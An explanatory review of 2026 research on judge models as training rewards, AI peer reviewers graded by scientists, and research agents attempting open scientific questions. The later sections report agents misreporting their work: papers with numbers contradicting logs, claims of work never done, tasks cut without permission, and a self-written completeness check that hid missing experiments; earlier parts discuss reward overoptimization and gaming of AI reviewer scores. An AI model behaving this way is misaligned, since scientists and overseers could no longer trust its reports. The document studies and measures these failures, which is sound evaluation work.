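In both papers, researchers or GPT-4 invented the preferences, and the graders judged how well the answers met them. Neither paper tested whether real users can say in advance what they want, or whether they are happier with the answers. Lee and colleagues warned that a model that follows any stated preference may be easier to misuse, and they included harmlessness in every system message partly for that reason.

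### Judge models as a reward

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Meta, applies judge models to training models on mathematics when the answers are hard to check. The paper lists its 21 authors alphabetically, so Kim's position as third doesn't indicate the size of the contribution. But Kim's internship at Meta was on synthetic data for reasoning, which matches the topic of the paper's first part.

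The team collected problems with answers such as equations, matrices and sets, instead of the usual numerical or multiple-choice questions. Their benchmark, PrincipiaBench, has 2,558 problems according to the introduction, but 2,158 (2,286 minus 128) according to the description of the filtering. The second number is probably right.

Part of PrincipiaBench consists of multiple-choice questions with the options removed. Removing them lowered the score of OpenAI's o3 on these questions from 69.10% to 57.19%, and that of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, from 69.33% to 53.74%, drops of about 12 and 16 points. The paper reports smaller drops, to 62.90% and 55.58%, because it uses each model's average over the whole benchmark, which includes other questions, as the second score. With ten options, lucky guesses would explain only three or four points of each drop, so the models had evidently been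 using the options to work backwards to an answer.

Grading answers to questions without multiple-choice options requires deciding whether two expressions mean the same thing. The usual rule-based checker, math-verify, can reject a correct answer because its terms are in a different order. Aggarwal and colleagues used o3 as the judge instead. They took 200 answers on which o3 and math-verify disagreed and had two people label each one. The labelers agreed on 168, and o3 was right in 94.05% of those. This is a good reason to prefer o3 to math-verify, but it doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy, because the sample excluded every answer on which o3 and math-verify agreed.

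The training data, the Principia Collection, has 248,748 problems. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, wrote them from lists of topics in mathematics and physics. It then answered each problem eight times, and the team kept an answer as the reference if at least five attempts matched. During training, a smaller model attempted each problem many times, and GPT-OSS-120B rewarded the attempts that matched the reference. Four small models gained between 7.22 and 18.35 points on PrincipiaBench.

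The same model had written the problems, supplied the answers and given the rewards. One objection is that this risks overoptimization. Training rewards a model whenever the judge accepts its answer, even if the answer is wrong, so the model may learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts instead of solving the problem.

In one of the paper's experiments, the team trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same problems with three different sources of reward. The model's average score across all the benchmarks started at 13.31%. It rose to 31.80% with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and to 16.30% with the rule-based checker, but fell to 9.54% with a small judge trained specially for checking answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model trained with the small judge fell from 12.5% to 0.42%. That judge had agreed with people on 82.74% of the 168 disputed answers, so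 a judge can do fairly well on a test against people and still make a model worse when used as the reward.

The AIME results are also the best reply to the objection. AIME answers are numbers, so a model cannot score well by pleasing a judge. All four models trained with GPT-OSS-120B's rewards improved on it by 7.5 to 17.5 points, so they had learned at least some mathematics.

The paper's second part removes the reference answers, so the judge must decide whether a solution is right without them. It offers three safeguards against a model that learns to get high scores for wrong solutions. The judge reasons in writing before it gives a score, is much stronger than the model in training, and is itself trained on that model's answers. The team trained Qwen3-32B as a judge on 18,774 examples, using GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts as the correct ones. They then used various judges to train Qwen3-1.7B,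 a much smaller model, and tested it on five mathematics competitions.

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 35.67% |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.12% |
| Qwen3-1.7B judging its own answers | 38.84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 41.29% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 41.88% |
| Qwen3-32B after training as a judge | 43.41% |

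The conventional reward models, which give a number without written reasoning, helped little. The stronger Qwen judge was clearly better than the weaker one. Training the judge added only another 1.5 points, and this gain is less certain because the score on one of the five competitions fell by 3.5 points. Giving the trained judge access to reference answers made almost no difference (43.24%), whereas Prometheus depended heavily on them.

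The team also found that merging weights again worked better than joint training. A model merged from one trained on mathematical expressions and one trained on numerical answers averaged 33.23%, while a model trained on both together averaged 29.92%.

These safeguards are less well tested on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. The team reports gains there too, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave the scores. Neither model supplied the reward during training, so the trained model cannot have learned their particular mistakes directly. They may still share some biases with the judges that did, such as scoring long or confident answers higher, so only human graders could show whether the answers had improved.

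## Studies with working scientists: AI peer reviewers and research agents

For two studies in 2026, Kim and a large group of co-authors used working scientists, who graded AI-written peer reviews in one and set the standard for AI-written research papers in the other. The work needed specialists because crowd workers can tell whether an answer is concise or friendly, but not whether a criticism of a physics paper is right.

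### Grading reviews one criticism at a time

In peer review, a journal asks other researchers to criticise a paper before deciding whether to publish it. Earlier studies of AI reviewers mostly checked whether the AI's scores or verdicts matched those of people. Kim and colleagues thought this a weak test, partly because human verdicts vary so much. In experiments at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Two reviewers can also reach the same verdict for different reasons.

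Kim is the first author of *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026). The team split reviews into items, each a single criticism of one aspect of a paper. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 items on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the human reviews, and the pre-review manuscripts were available, so the AI reviewers could work from the same versions as the human reviewers.

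The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each worked as an agent with access to the manuscript, figures and source code. The team blocked the publishers' websites so that the agents could not find the published paper or its reviews.

The scientists asked up to three questions about each item:

1. Is it correct? The problem must really exist in the paper, and the reviewer must state it clearly.
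2. If so, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant? A significant item would meaningfully improve the paper if the author acted on it.
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

Each question depends on the one before, because an item can be significant only if it is correct, and its evidence matters little unless it is significant. To pass all three, an item had to be correct, fully significant and well evidenced. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper, for comparison with the AI reviewers.

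| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct items (0 to 2) | Well evidenced | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human by about 12 points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 20. The other two models' leads could easily be due to chance. Between 14% and 18% of the three models' items were wrong or unclear, compared with 8% of the top-rated human's. GPT-5.2 still scored higher because its correct items were more often important.

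This doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 wrote better reviews. The prompt limited AI reviewers to five items, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues call the cap a stricter bar for the AI, but it may have helped, since a reviewer limited to five items will probably leave out minor points such as typos. The percentages also don't show how many useful criticisms each reviewer made. Across all the gradings, 544 of the top-rated humans' items passed all three questions, about twice as many as GPT-5.2's 259. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged the top-rated human's better on slightly more than half of the papers and GPT-5.2's equal or better on the other 48.6%.

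Two scientists independently graded 27 of the papers. They agreed on 85.8% of items about correctness and 88.0% about evidence, but only 59.9% about significance. The first two figures are less impressive than they look. Most items were correct, so two graders would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time by chance, based on the paper's Cohen's kappa of 0.28 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less distorted by lopsided data. It was 0.82 for correctness but 0.44 for significance, where the AI reviewers gained most of their advantage.

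### What AI reviewers find and miss

Journals use several reviewers because different people notice different problems. To measure how much reviewers overlapped, Kim and colleagues paired the items in each review with those in every other review of the same paper. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the items in each of the 65,704 pairs made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. The items matched in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, but only about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

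Review length explains part of this sixfold gap. Suppose two reviewers share a quarter of their points. If each makes four points, one of the 16 possible pairs of points matches, or about 6%, but if each makes nine, only about 3% of pairs match. AI reviews had about half as many items as human ones, so length explains roughly a factor of two, and a threefold difference remains.

GPT-5.4 made some mistakes too. In a test on 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 87.1% of the true matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the other pairs. The team corrected for this with a standard formula:

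true rate = (measured rate − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032)

The false matches were about as common as real matches between human reviewers, so the smaller percentages are rather uncertain even after the correction.

About 26% of the AI items matched nothing in the human reviews, with a 95% interval of 16% to 35%. The scientists rated 81.8% of these items correct, and 48.1% passed all three questions, compared with 54.8% of the items that a human had also raised. AI reviewers therefore find real problems that people miss, though these are slightly less important on average. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, about the same as a second human (25.8%). Three AI reviewers together raised 46.3%, so an author whose reviewers were all AI would miss more than half of the human criticisms.

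Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' 260 critical comments on the AI reviews into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for publishing too little detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis, but a scientist replied that CERN keeps such material internal and does not expect authors to share it. Such complaints may sometimes be fair, since a field's norms are not always good. Another 46 comments were about harsh or unrealistic demands.

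A further 37 involved reading errors, in which the AI reviewer called something missing that was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution had failed to correct a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. Kim and colleagues attributed these errors to the volume of files, since an agent that fills its context window summarises what it has read and loses details. The scientists also praised the AI reviewers, most often for checking statistics and reading the source code. One scientist admitted to rarely reading the code because it takes so long.

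### PeerReview Bench and the CMU Paper Reviewer

All three AI reviewers have since been superseded, and repeating 469 hours of grading for every new model would be impractical. The team therefore built PeerReview Bench, which uses 78 of the papers and a judge model that asks the same three questions. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's items that pass all three. Recall is the share of the good human items that the AI reviewer also raises. The overall score, F1, combines them:

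F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Newer models did not score higher. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.9 and its successor Opus 4.7 scored 50.5, while GPT-5.2 scored 47.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 41.4. GPT-5.4 had very high precision (93.8%) but raised 26.6% of the good human items.

These precision figures need some caution because the benchmark seems to overrate GPT-5.2, and possibly other models that write in a similar way. The benchmark passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's items, while the scientists had passed 60.0%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the two figures were close, at 53.4% and 50.2%. In tests, the candidate judge models agreed with scientists about as often as scientists agreed with each other, but Kim and colleagues list leniency towards technically detailed items as one of the judge's faults.

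The team also turned its reviewing agent into a free, open-source service, the CMU Paper Reviewer, for authors who want criticism before they submit a paper. It suggests an edit for each problem, and authors can dispute a criticism, which the AI defends or withdraws. With GPT-5.4 and a limit of 15 items, the service scored 58.6 on PeerReview Bench, ahead of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer at 51.7. Its precision was 95.5%, slightly higher than with a limit of five. This is some evidence that the cap in the main study did not inflate the AI reviewers' results, though it comes from the same lenient judge.

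### Should AI write peer reviews?

Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers but not replace them. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in an ICML position paper, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, that today's AI systems should not write reviews at all. They set two minimum conditions: AI reviewers must preserve the variety of expert opinion, and authors must not be able to raise their scores without improving the science. In their view, current systems fail both.

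Like Kim, they found that AI reviews vary less than human reviews. They measured how similar reviews were in wording and content, on a scale where 1 means identical. For 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.882 and human reviews 0.811. AI reviewers also repeated themselves across papers, and the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. Among the 75,800 reviews that ICLR actually received, similarity between reviews of different papers averaged 0.486 for AI-written reviews and 0.467 for the rest, a much smaller difference. This measure partly reflects style, so Kim's comparison of individual criticisms is the better evidence.

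The second condition raises a problem that Kim's study did not test. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper and its AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. Nobody checked the rewritten papers, but the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Some of the increase could reflect clearer writing, which human reviewers might reward too. But authors can do the same with almost no effort, and no conference rule currently forbids it.

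The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kim's team found that replacing one human reviewer with an AI raises the overlap among a paper's reviewers only slightly, from about 3% of pairs to 5%. This is a good argument against excluding AI, but it measures overlap only within each paper. If a conference used the same model on every paper, the model's blind spots would affect all of them. Gaming matters most when an AI reviewer's score counts towards the decision. Together, the evidence supports adding AI comments, without a score, to a full set of human reviews. Baumann and colleagues themselves cite a trial at AAAI 2026, another AI conference, in which participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria but still considered them complementary to human ones.

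### Into the Unknown

*Into the Unknown* (October 2026) tests agents that do the research themselves. It lists Young-Jun Lee first and Kim second, but Kanke (2026) cites it in *rTaste* with Kim first, so the order probably changed between versions.

Open research questions have no known answers to grade against, so Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, how they would follow up their own papers. The scientists proposed 15 directions that they believed nobody had published, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its results become useless. For each direction, the scientists stated what a successful paper would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 drafted the instructions and rubrics from their answers, and the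 scientists made 112 edits to the drafts.

Nine agents attempted all 15 directions, which gave 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. The agents had no time limit, and the team restarted them up to five times to review and improve their work. A paper had to meet three conditions:

- Integrity: it contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims. For example, every reported number must match the logs.
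- Completeness: the agent has supplied all the required results, code and records.
- Sufficiency: the work achieves what the scientist asked for.

Each condition consists of many separate checks, and under strict grading a paper must pass every one, so even a fairly good paper can fail. If a paper faced 30 independent checks and had a 98% chance of passing each, its chance of passing them all would be 0.98^30, or about 55%. GPT-6-Astra, the best agent, passed 84% of the checks for completeness and sufficiency, and at that rate the chance would be about 0.5%. These figures are only illustrative because real checks are not independent, and one mistake can cause a paper to fail several.

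No paper met all three conditions. For each condition, the table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers met it under strict grading and how many passed at least 90% of its checks.

| Agent | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, strict | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, strict | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 13 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
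| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The integrity results are the most worrying, because 114 of the 135 papers failed. Lee and colleagues call these papers "not honest", which is too strong for some of them, since the most common fault, a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), can be accidental. But 85 papers reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Scientists could not rely on papers with such faults, even if the faults were accidental.

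The sufficiency results are harder to interpret because nobody had pursued these directions before. There were no human follow-ups to grade in the same way, so it is unclear how often a good scientist would pass. Twelve papers passed at least 90% of the checks, so some agents came fairly close.

### Was the judge reliable?

GPT-6-Astra graded every paper, including its own, four times, and a check counted as passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed.

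To test the judge, Lee and colleagues showed the original authors three AI-written papers each, without saying which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of the authors' points about whether a paper had met its goal. It was less reliable on matters the rubrics were not designed for, agreeing on average per paper with 80% of the major weaknesses that the rubrics covered and 69% of the covered points about scientific quality and impact. One author complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method, while the judge had rated the discussion as substantive.

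The team also had two judges grade the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6-Astra gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Neither test rules out that the judge favours its own work. The authors saw only papers from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, and a biased judge can still be consistent. Such a bias cannot explain why every paper failed, but it could have widened GPT-6-Astra's lead.

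### Why the agents failed

Lee and colleagues read the agents' work on 64 of the papers and found three recurring behaviours. In 58 cases, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it recognised it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker result instead of trying again. In 21, it reduced the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments.

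In one case of lenient checking, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two sizes, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a completeness check based on that schedule instead of the original plan. The check reported all 41 experiments complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews, so it never noticed that four planned experiments were missing.

Working longer did not seem to help the agents. When Lee and colleagues compared each agent's runs on different papers, the longer runs scored no better than the shorter ones.

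In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with a different method. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked researchers who wrote the original papers to review the results. The agents completed all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests and never fundamentally changed course. They also got feedback from AI reviewers, including the CMU Paper Reviewer. The final AI reviews raised many of the problems the human reviewers later stressed, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

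Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results in their main runs, which used Claude Opus 4.8, but in *Into the Unknown*, all 15 of that model's papers failed on integrity. The difference may come mostly from the definitions, since under strict grading a single mismatch between paper and code fails a paper, even if the agent did not try to mislead anyone. Two papers are also too few to show how common misrepresentation is.

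Stronger models have appeared since *Into the Unknown*, so its scores may already understate what the best agents can do. In October, Kanke tested six models, including the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, on proposing small experiments. Model judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. But the experiment an agent ranked first was not clearly better than the one it wrote first, so agents may still be weak at choosing what to pursue.

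AI has meanwhile proved major open theorems in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof and reject any faulty step. The failures in *Into the Unknown* are consistent with this, because no program can similarly check whether a set of simulations answers a plasma physicist's question. The agents had to judge that themselves, and they often accepted inadequate work.
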